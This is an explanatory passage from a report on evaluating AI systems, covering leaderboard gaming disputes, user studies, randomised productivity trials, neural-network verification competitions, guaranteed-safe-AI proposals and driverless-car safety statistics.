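LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the simulated gains depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. They added that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. They also said that any developer could test variants and that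 the policy had been public since March 2024.

LMArena is probably right about how much luck affects scores, and its estimate agrees with the calculation above. But its point about noise doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who chooses the best score is exploiting that noise. When the variants really differ, choosing the best one is legitimate if voters' taste is a good guide to quality. If it isn't, developers will select for whatever pleases voters, such as long answers. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of its critics work for Cohere, whose models are ranked on it.

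The leaderboard's operators said, for example, that Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it entered was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The high score therefore belonged to a model that the public did not get.

Developers can also train on what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture that was 70% arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show a similar gain among human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate very closely with the arena's.

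The rules have changed since then. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Under its current policy, Arena (2026) marks the score of any model that was tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release. Arena also promises a public list of retired models, which the critics had requested. But it has not met their main demand, to publish every score, because developers may still test several variants and see the results privately. LMArena had also promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard, whereas Arena now commits only to releasing some of its data.

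New votes remove the advantage of a lucky score. They don't help if the developer has tuned the model to the voters' taste, because the new voters will probably share that taste.

### Studies of whole conversations

A vote doesn't record what the user was trying to do or whether they managed to do it. The arena's operators have started to look at this too. Their Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks AI agents by what happens during a session, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file or asks for another attempt. These signals can be misleading. For example, Agent Arena's first score for responding to corrections was based only on what an agent did just after a user corrected it, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the score in September.

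Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) introduced a more systematic approach, HALIE, in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*. People used four language models for five kinds of task: conversation, answering questions, crosswords, summarising and inventing metaphors. The researchers logged both the exchanges and the final results. They also distinguished users' own judgements from those of outsiders, and the quality of the work from how much people liked the process. A crossword solver might enjoy a fluent model that keeps suggesting wrong words, and a single rating would not show this. Models that performed better on their own were not always better when people used them.

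Correctness and helpfulness can also differ, as Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*. Their participants, who ranged from undergraduates to professors, asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 for help with undergraduate-level proofs and rated each reply separately for mathematical correctness and helpfulness. The two ratings usually rose together, with notable exceptions. A correct reply can be useless, for instance if it restates a definition the participant already knows, and a faulty proof may still contain the idea they needed.

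The study could separate helpfulness from correctness because its participants knew enough mathematics to spot errors. Patients can say whether a triage chatbot was helpful, but the hospital would need nurses to read the same conversations and judge whether the advice was right. Comparing the two sets of ratings would identify the dangerous conversations, which patients rate highly but nurses mark as wrong.

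*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación et al., 2026) studied conversations that people had for their own reasons. For two weeks, 26 students used ChatGPT as usual and submitted conversations that seemed worth reflecting on. For each one, they reported their purpose, how it had gone and how satisfied they were. Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but students did not achieve their goal in 23.1% of the conversations.

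Longer exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as single questions. The researchers think long conversations reflect difficulty, not engagement. People ask more follow-up questions when the first answer is bad, so the result doesn't mean that follow-up questions cause failure. Length would mean something different for a triage chatbot, which has to ask follow-up questions to do its job.

The failure rate is rough, since it comes from 194 conversations that 25 of the students chose to submit. It also leaves out failures the students didn't notice, which are important. Ojewale and colleagues counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's comments or rating indicated one, so a conversation in which the student accepted a wrong answer without complaint would count as a success.

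### Randomised trials

Even a perfect record of a conversation can't show what the person would have done without the system. A patient who goes to hospital on a chatbot's advice might have gone anyway, and nobody can observe what the same patient would do both with and without the chatbot.

A randomised controlled trial solves this for groups. If chance decides who gets the chatbot, the two groups will be alike on average in age, illness, common sense and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The difference between their average outcomes then estimates the average effect:

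effect = average outcome with access − average outcome without access

Suppose 80% of 1,000 patients offered a chatbot choose the right level of care, compared with 76% of 1,000 patients without it. The estimated effect of offering the chatbot is 4 percentage points. Its standard error, calculated as for the difference between two benchmark scores, is about 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 7.6 points. If half the patients offered the chatbot ignored it, the effect on those who used it could be about twice as large.

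Most trials of AI assistance have been about work. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) summarises two early ones. In customer support, an AI tool raised productivity by 14%. Professionals who used ChatGPT for writing tasks took 40% less time, and their work was 18% better.

*AI and the future of work*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a trial intended to cover a wider range of work. AISI chose four activities common to many occupations and designed a task for each that required no specialist knowledge. It recruited 500 people online and gave a random subset access to a leading language model from early 2025. AI graders marked the work against a rubric, and people checked a sample.

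Participants with access scored 25% higher on average and earned 61% more points per minute, AISI's measure of productivity. The results varied greatly by task, as the table shows. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Task | Quality | Time taken | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | – | – |
| Drafting technical specifications | +23% | – | – |
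| Organising and planning work | – | – | – |
| Interpreting information for others | – | −42% | +102% |
| All four together | +25% | – | +61% |

The overall productivity figure is uncertain because it depends on how much time people saved. Points per minute is the score divided by the time, so if scores rose by 25%, a 61% rise in productivity implies that people also took about 22% less time. But the trial found no statistically significant difference in time, so the true time saving, and therefore the productivity gain, could be much smaller. A score of 10 in five minutes also counts the same as a score of 20 in ten minutes, which would be wrong for any task where a half-finished answer is worthless.

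The AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that AI helped less with planning because the task was open-ended. Human and AI graders also agreed least on this task (0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for the others), and inconsistent grading makes a real effect harder to detect. Each comparison was also small, because the 500 people were divided among four tasks and two groups. AISI calls the results preliminary.

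### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR obtained a very different result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

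METR randomised tasks rather than people, so it could compare each programmer's work with and without AI. With only 16 programmers, randomising people could by chance have put the fastest few in one group, and their speed could have hidden the effect of the AI.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The gap between belief and measurement is perhaps a more lasting result than the slowdown. People who misjudge the direction of an effect on their own work can't reliably report it in a survey, and the same doubt applies to a patient who says a chatbot was helpful.

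METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR did not trust these figures, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. In February 2026, METR said that programmers were probably gaining more from AI than a year before, and that it would change the trial's design.

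Random assignment worked in the follow-up, but it can only balance the people and tasks that enter a trial. A hospital would face the same problem if patients who already relied on ChatGPT refused to join a study that might forbid them from using it.

### Threats to a trial of AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* applies established rules for experiments to AI and sets out 33 guidelines. Many of the problems it covers are more severe in AI trials than in, say, drug trials.

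A supplier can change a model during a trial, whereas a drug stays the same throughout. If the hospital's chatbot gets a new model halfway through, the result is an average over two products and may not be accurate for either. The guidelines therefore recommend fixing the version and recording the prompts and settings.

Participants also change as they learn which questions an AI system handles well and when to distrust it, so a trial in their first week may understate what they will gain later. The guidelines cite interviews with 16 researchers who have run such trials and who described users' changing skills as a recurring difficulty. Learning is especially a problem in a design like METR's, where the same person works with and without AI. A programmer may learn a technique from the AI and later use it unaided, which makes the two conditions look more alike.

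Participants in the comparison group may use AI anyway. Suppose a chatbot would raise the share of right decisions by 10 percentage points compared with no AI. If 30% of the comparison group use an equally good one, the measured difference will be only 7 points. This underestimates the effect of AI compared with no AI, but it doesn't bias a comparison with what patients already do.

Researchers may also choose outcomes because they are easy to score. AI can raise marks without improving the reasoning they are supposed to reflect, by making work longer or more fluent, much as long answers win votes in an arena. Speed has a similar weakness, because a chatbot could save a lot of time per conversation by sending every patient to hospital. The hospital therefore has to measure whether patients got the right care, even though that means following them up for weeks.

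Trials with several outcomes are also prone to false positives. AISI compared three outcomes on each of four tasks and marked results as significant at thresholds as lenient as 10%. Even if AI had no effect, about one of the 12 comparisons would be expected to pass at 10%. The guidelines set a much stricter threshold of 0.5% for announcing a new effect, which requires an estimate of about 2.8 standard errors. The 4-point benefit in the hospital example is only about 2.2 standard errors, so it misses that threshold.

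Finally, a trial's result depends on its participants, tasks and tools. The guidelines advise treating a single trial as evidence about one set-up, not about AI in general. METR's programmers knew their projects intimately, so the AI could add little to their knowledge, whereas AISI gave people unfamiliar tasks that needed no expertise. The slowdown in METR's trial and the gains in AISI's can therefore both be real. Similarly, a chatbot that helps young adults judge a sore throat may not help a retired nurse who has seen many.

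## Formal verification and testing against a specification

A randomised trial shows what happened to the patients who took part, but the hospital's lawyers also want assurance about patients who have not yet written in. Engineers have long had to give this kind of assurance about aircraft, brakes and medical devices. They write down what the system must do, then check the system against that specification, by mathematical proof where possible and otherwise by testing.

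### Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation whether it serves its purpose in the setting where people will use it.

Suppose the hospital's contract requires the chatbot to answer within three seconds, give exactly one of the four recommendations, and show the emergency number whenever it recommends an ambulance. The supplier could verify all three requirements, but the chatbot would still fail validation if frightened patients overlooked the number, or if it gave useless advice about small children because the contract didn't mention them.

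*Outline* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a plan for a standard on evaluating AI. It uses "evaluation" as the general term, defines verification and validation as evaluations with particular goals, and treats testing as one method among many. NIST adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the user and the setting. Those who have this knowledge, such as a hospital that knows its patients, often can't see how the model works, and the model's developer may not know how the hospital will use it.

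Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCLE*, propose a validation procedure that begins with the concerns of the people affected. In their example, a school worries that teachers and students will defer to a chatbot. The evaluators translate this worry into something observable, such as changes in how carefully people review the chatbot's material, and track it over time in ordinary use. This resembles the studies of human users described above and is just as demanding. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many teams could not sustain it alone.

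### Two meanings of TEVV

Burden and colleagues use the term TEVV for research that draws on formal software verification. Researchers in this area define precisely what they measure and try to establish a bound, such as a minimum level of performance under stated conditions. US agencies use the term for AI evaluation in general. In May 2026, NIST said its TEVV task group aims to help people find out whether an AI system meets its designers' requirements and is good enough for its intended job. Benchmarks, clinical trials and user interviews could all help with that.

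Because the survey and NIST use "TEVV" in different senses, people can easily misunderstand each other. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models, told NIST that "AI evaluation is not limited to TEVV" and listed benchmarking, safety evaluations and other paradigms as further kinds of evaluation. That is true in the survey's sense of TEVV, but NIST's sense already includes these other kinds.

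NIST published an outline of its standard in July 2025 and still listed only the outline a year later, although a companion document on how to describe AI models and datasets had reached a full public draft. In August 2026 the agency published a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments until October. It is a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives, with no standard list of tests. According to *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026), NIST also warns in the draft that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target.

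NIST also runs evaluations itself. Its *SI measurement and evaluation* ("SI" means "super intelligence") traces this work to tests of automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s. In its new Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, NIST tests submitted models on private datasets that nobody can use for training. Burden and colleagues would call this benchmarking. So if a supplier announces that its triage chatbot "has completed TEVV", the hospital can't tell whether the supplier proved something, ran a benchmark or interviewed nurses.

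### Proving a property of a neural network

Testing can't cover every input to a neural network, but a proof sometimes can, because the network is a known formula. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs and usually applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

To prove that a network meets a specification, an engineer first defines a region of inputs, such as every version of a photograph in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The engineer then states the property to be proved, for example that the network still labels the photograph correctly, and calculates bounds on the network's output over the whole region. If even the worst output within those bounds has the property, the property holds for every input in the region.

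A tiny network with two inputs shows how this works:

*f* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

Let *x*₁ lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries lower and upper bounds through the network. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies in [1.3, 1.7] and the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ in [0.3, 0.7]. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The lower bound on the output is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the upper bound is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

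This proves that *f* is always above 0.5, but not that it is always above 0.7, although that is also true. The real range is [0.8, 1.2], because when both terms are positive, *x*₁ cancels out and *f* equals 2*x*₂. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it treats the *x*₁ in each term as a separate variable. For *f* to reach 0.6, *x*₁ would have to be 0.9 in the first term and 1.1 in the second.

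A failed proof of this kind is therefore not evidence that the property is false. To show that a property is false, the engineer needs a counterexample. For instance, *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.4 give *f* = 0.8, which disproves the claim that *f* is always above 0.9.

### Closing the gap

Cutting the region into pieces can tighten the bounds. If the engineer cuts the range of *x*₁ into *k* equal parts and bounds each part separately, the lower bound on *f* becomes 0.8 − 0.2/*k*. Three parts give 0.73, which proves that *f* is above 0.7.

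Another way is to carry formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. In the example, this finds 2*x*₂ immediately and gives the exact range. It gets harder when a neuron is "unstable", meaning that its input can be either positive or negative within the region. Suppose *x*₂ can be anything from 0.4 to 1.2. The difference *z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ now lies between −0.3 and 0.7, so ReLU sometimes changes it and sometimes doesn't. But ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line 0.7*z* + 0.21, which meets it at both ends of the range. Putting the line in place of ReLU gives

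*f* ≥ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (0.7*z* + 0.21) = 0.3*x*₁ + 1.7*x*₂ − 0.21 ≥ 0.74

Interval arithmetic would give a lower bound of only 0.6, but the true minimum is 0.8. To prove that *f* is above 0.75, the engineer can treat the two cases separately. Where *z* is positive, *f* is 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.8. Where *z* is negative, *f* is *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 1.3.

A complete verifier automates this with a method called branch and bound. It computes bounds, splits the problem wherever they are too loose, and repeats this on each part until it has proved the property everywhere or found a counterexample. With unlimited time, it would settle every question of this kind about a ReLU network.

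Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 of them could need 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Splitting the input ranges instead is no better for images. A small colour picture has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would create 2^3,072 pieces, a number with 925 digits. Verifiers avoid most of this work because good bounds settle many cases at once, but how many depends on the network and the property.

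There is also a theoretical reason to expect some very hard cases. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Any 3-SAT problem can be rewritten as a verification problem for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known method can do.

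### What researchers have verified

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. One of the ten standard properties is that the network never outputs that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on a single network each, which makes 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

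These problems are now part of an annual competition whose organisers run every verifier on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit, such as 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. The table shows some of the networks.

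| Networks | Purpose | Parameters | Inputs | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve | Certifying that a controller is safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 |
| SafeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| ViT | Classifying images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

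The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems, compared with 30 sets in 2026.

The 94% covers only the competition's problems, so it doesn't measure how many real networks can be verified. Almost a third of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers, and a set of problems enters the main track only if at least half the participants vote for it. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits a problem into cases, settled 46%. The problems also change from year to year, so the share can't be used to measure progress. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding a set of problems designed to track it.

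How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. One set of problems comes from a program that gives a network more unstable neurons without changing its outputs, which makes the same property harder to prove. Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify, although this usually lowers its accuracy.

Six image classifiers in the competition show how training a network to resist changes to an image can lower its accuracy. Their makers trained them to resist small changes and then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a set of images showing ten kinds of object, one classifier labelled 83.5% of the images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier proved that the label stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. Another network, trained for changes of up to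 8 steps, labelled 57.2% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved that the label stays correct under changes of that size for 35.5%.

A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its proved share was only 60.3%. The lower share doesn't show that the wider network is less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network, and the extra timeouts are enough to account for the whole difference. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks ran out of time.

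### What a proof covers

A proof covers every input in the stated region, which testing cannot do, but it implies nothing about inputs outside that region. These regions are often very small. In one set of problems, the task is to verify whether a robot's camera would still recognise an object after moving, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The proven property may also be narrower than it sounds. A proof that a collision-avoidance network never reports a clear path in a given situation doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other, because the sensors may be wrong or the pilot may ignore the advice.

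The verifier itself can contain mistakes. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, yet one new tool gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers, mostly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and the winner gave one.

False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The competition therefore includes some problems with known answers, such as networks built from 3-SAT problems that the organisers have already solved, and others with counterexamples hidden where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

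Rounding causes a subtler problem because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers and a network may give slightly different outputs on different machines. In earlier years the competition accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another disproved it, and both could count as right. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the limits exactly, but a tool still gets its points if the network's output misses them by no more than 0.0001. The organisers don't treat such a result as evidence against another tool's proof.

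Some tools that enter verification competitions don't prove everything they report. SobolBox samples many inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its author describes this method as high-confidence but unsound, and the result is in effect a red-teaming result.

### Why language models resist proof

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and the largest open language models have several thousand times as many. NIST writes that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable". Burden and colleagues likewise found that language models lack provable guarantees.

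Even with faster verifiers, formal verification would still need a precise specification of harm, and nobody has one. The hospital could require that whenever a message contains one of 50 alarming phrases, the reply contains the emergency number. That rule is precise enough to verify, but it misses the man who describes "a tight band round my ribs". A reply could also satisfy it by telling the patient that there is no need to call the number. Each fix would make the rule longer and leave other gaps. NIST says more generally that some requirements can't be made precise enough to verify.

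Even the input region is hard to define for text. For images, it can be a set of small changes, because a slightly darker photograph still shows the same thing. For text, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on meaning, because changing one word can reverse what a message means and a complete rewording can preserve it.

SafeNLP, the competition's set of sentence problems, shows how far this work has progressed. One of its two networks was trained on a collection of questions to medical chatbots. The researchers reword each sentence in many ways, use a language model to convert the original and the new versions into lists of numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The verifier must prove that a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons puts every point in the box in the same class as the original sentence.

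If this succeeds, the classifier handles all the tested rewordings and infinitely many points between them. But a patient's own wording may fall outside the box, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers or the chatbot that writes the reply. The makers of SafeNLP suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems. At the hospital, such a filter could send possible emergencies straight to a nurse. The guarantee would cover the filter's response to certain messages, and only ordinary testing would support the rest of the conversation.

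### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that proofs could nevertheless make powerful AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may guarantee only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

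The argument doesn't require anyone to verify the large AI model itself. Suppose a hospital wants software to control an insulin pump. A language model could write the software, and engineers would need to prove only that this much simpler program keeps the patient's blood sugar within safe limits. It wouldn't matter how the language model works, or even whether it is trustworthy, because the hospital would reject any program without a valid proof. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one.

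The weak point of formal verification is the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that a proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. The proof for the insulin pump may assume that the patient eats regularly and that the sensor works. No one has a model of biology and human behaviour nearly detailed enough for the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered diseases. Even with a perfect model, engineers would need accurate measurements of the world's current state to apply it.

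Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact, because it can allow for a wide range of possibilities and a monitor can switch to a simple backup controller when events depart from the model's assumptions. This works well for a pump, where engineers know the main variables and have a safe fallback. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant that can write anything to anyone. The proposal therefore seems most promising for AI that designs or controls well-understood machines.

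Small versions of the scheme already exist. In the competition's cersyve problems, researchers combine the equations of a physical system, its controller and its safety limits into one network. The verifier then has to prove, for every state within set bounds, that a region of states marked as safe respects the limits and that the system never leaves this region once inside it. However, these systems have only two to six variables, and the researchers wrote the equations themselves.

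The tools also take less work to build than they used to. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the competition recorded no wrong answers from it. This supports the hope that AI can do much of the work of verification, but it isn't evidence that AI can supply accurate world models.

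Industrial use has lagged behind. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, surveyed AI agents in power systems, autonomous vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. In all four fields they found limited use of formal verification together with monitoring during operation.

### Testing under stated operating conditions

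When engineers can't prove that a system is safe, they can test it against a specification. They begin by stating the conditions in which it is meant to work, which car makers call the operational design domain. For a driverless taxi, this might be certain streets of one city, at up to 45 miles per hour, without snow. ISO 21448, an international safety standard, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because the designers never considered a situation. Al-Refai and colleagues explain that the standard emphasises defining the operational design domain, detecting when the system has left it, and switching to a safe fallback, such as pulling over.

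The hospital could similarly limit the chatbot to adults who write in English about their own symptoms, and have it pass everyone else to a nurse. This makes the safety claim narrower and much easier to test. But the chatbot then has to recognise when a message is outside its domain, and the hospital needs to test that too, for instance with messages from parents who don't mention that the patient is three years old.

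Within the domain, engineers design scenarios. They might have a child-sized dummy run out from behind a parked van, then vary the car's speed, the distance, the light, the rain and the position of the van. Ten values for each of these five factors give 100,000 combinations, so they test most in simulation and a few on a closed track.

Testing a car in designed scenarios can reveal rare dangers that ordinary driving would take far too long to encounter. Suppose a child runs into the road in front of the car once in 10 million miles, and the car fails in one of every 1,000 tests of that scenario. It should then hit a child this way about once in 10 billion miles, which is too rare for any fleet to measure by driving. The estimate depends on the accuracy of both rates and leaves out every danger that nobody thought to test. If the tests are simulated, it also depends on how realistic the simulation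 is.

### How many miles show that a car is safe

The alternative is to drive and count crashes, including those caused by dangers nobody thought of. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher (3 / 0.0000000109, by the zero-failure rule used for red teaming). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

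A single death, even one caused by another driver, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing the cars are 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet, because the two rates being compared are similar. They concluded that test driving alone can't establish the safety of driverless cars before the public uses them.

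Less serious events are more common, so they provide evidence much sooner. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches their injury rate. But a car could avoid many minor collisions and still be bad at preventing the rare fatal ones, so a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths.

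Driverless fleets have now driven enough miles for researchers to test part of this. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rate of Waymo's taxis over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same four American cities. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury (95% interval 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

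The researchers work for Waymo, and the comparison depends on their estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same streets. That estimate would have to be badly wrong to explain such a large difference. The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, but even its lower end would be a considerable improvement. The result applies to the places and conditions where Waymo chose to operate, and doesn't show how the cars would do on icy mountain roads.

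Deaths remain much harder to assess. By September 2025, Waymo's taxis had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about 1.4 deaths over that distance, with a 25% chance of none. A record of this length could show that the cars were many times deadlier than human drivers, but not that they were somewhat safer.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo updates its software, so its record combines many versions. If each update is at least as safe as the last, the older miles still count as evidence, but that assumption needs testing. Engineers can rerun their designed scenarios on every new version before it carries passengers, which they can't do with 127 million miles of driving.

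## Studies that tested the same systems in more than one way

Designed scenarios and miles on the road both provide evidence about a driverless car, but someone has to measure the same cars both ways to learn whether those that do well in the scenarios crash less. The same is true of language models. The hospital would like its 500 written cases to predict what a trial with patients would find, but only a study that includes both kinds of test can show whether they do.

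Two tests can agree on how well each system does, or only on how the systems rank. A hospital choosing among five chatbots mainly needs the ranking to be right, but to decide whether to offer a chatbot at all, it needs to know how well the chatbot will do.

### Medical advice with and without real people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on a question close to the hospital's. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A comparison group used whatever they would normally use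 at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers also tested the three models without people. In one test, the model read the full scenario and answered the questions itself. In another, a language model played the patient and asked the chatbot for help. The table gives averages for these two tests and upper limits for the three groups of real participants.

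| Who used the model | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the model read the full scenario) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A real participant | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a model chose the right level of care about as often as the comparison group, but they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The comparison group's odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times as high.

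Information got lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out important symptoms. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants then failed to pick out the good suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in participants' final answers. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

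Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had an advantage. This doesn't affect the results for level of care, because everyone chose exactly one level. The average gap there was still at least 12 percentage points.

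Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real participants. They chose the right level of care about as often as the models did alone, which would suggest that conversation does not reduce accuracy. They also gave little indication of which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real participants with the same model did only about 2 to 3 points better, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios.

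Customer service tests have a similar problem. Caban describes a study in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated shoppers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the shopper. Tests with simulated shoppers overestimated the agent's success rate on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the results.

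Examination questions didn't predict the trial's results either. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios. These scores were largely unrelated to how participants did, and in several cases a model scored over 80% where its users scored under 20%.

The participants acted out written scenarios, and people who are really ill may be more careful or more frightened. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them will also do better.

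### Commonsense tests and tasks with more context

Scores can also fail to carry over when no people are involved and only the task changes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 open models from six families on four popular multiple-choice tests of common sense, and then on eight tasks that require similar reasoning in a fuller context, such as working out what a character falsely believes or recognising an indirect request.

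The commonsense tests consistently predicted results on only two of the eight tasks, the false-belief task and TRIP, which involves tracking physical changes over a series of actions. WinoGrande, a test of what ambiguous words refer to, had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task. Most other correlations were weak or inconsistent, and some were negative.

The ranks of 23 models on a commonsense test and a contextual task differed by six places on average. Unrelated rankings would differ by an average of 7.7 places, so one ranking predicted the other only a little better than a random ordering would.

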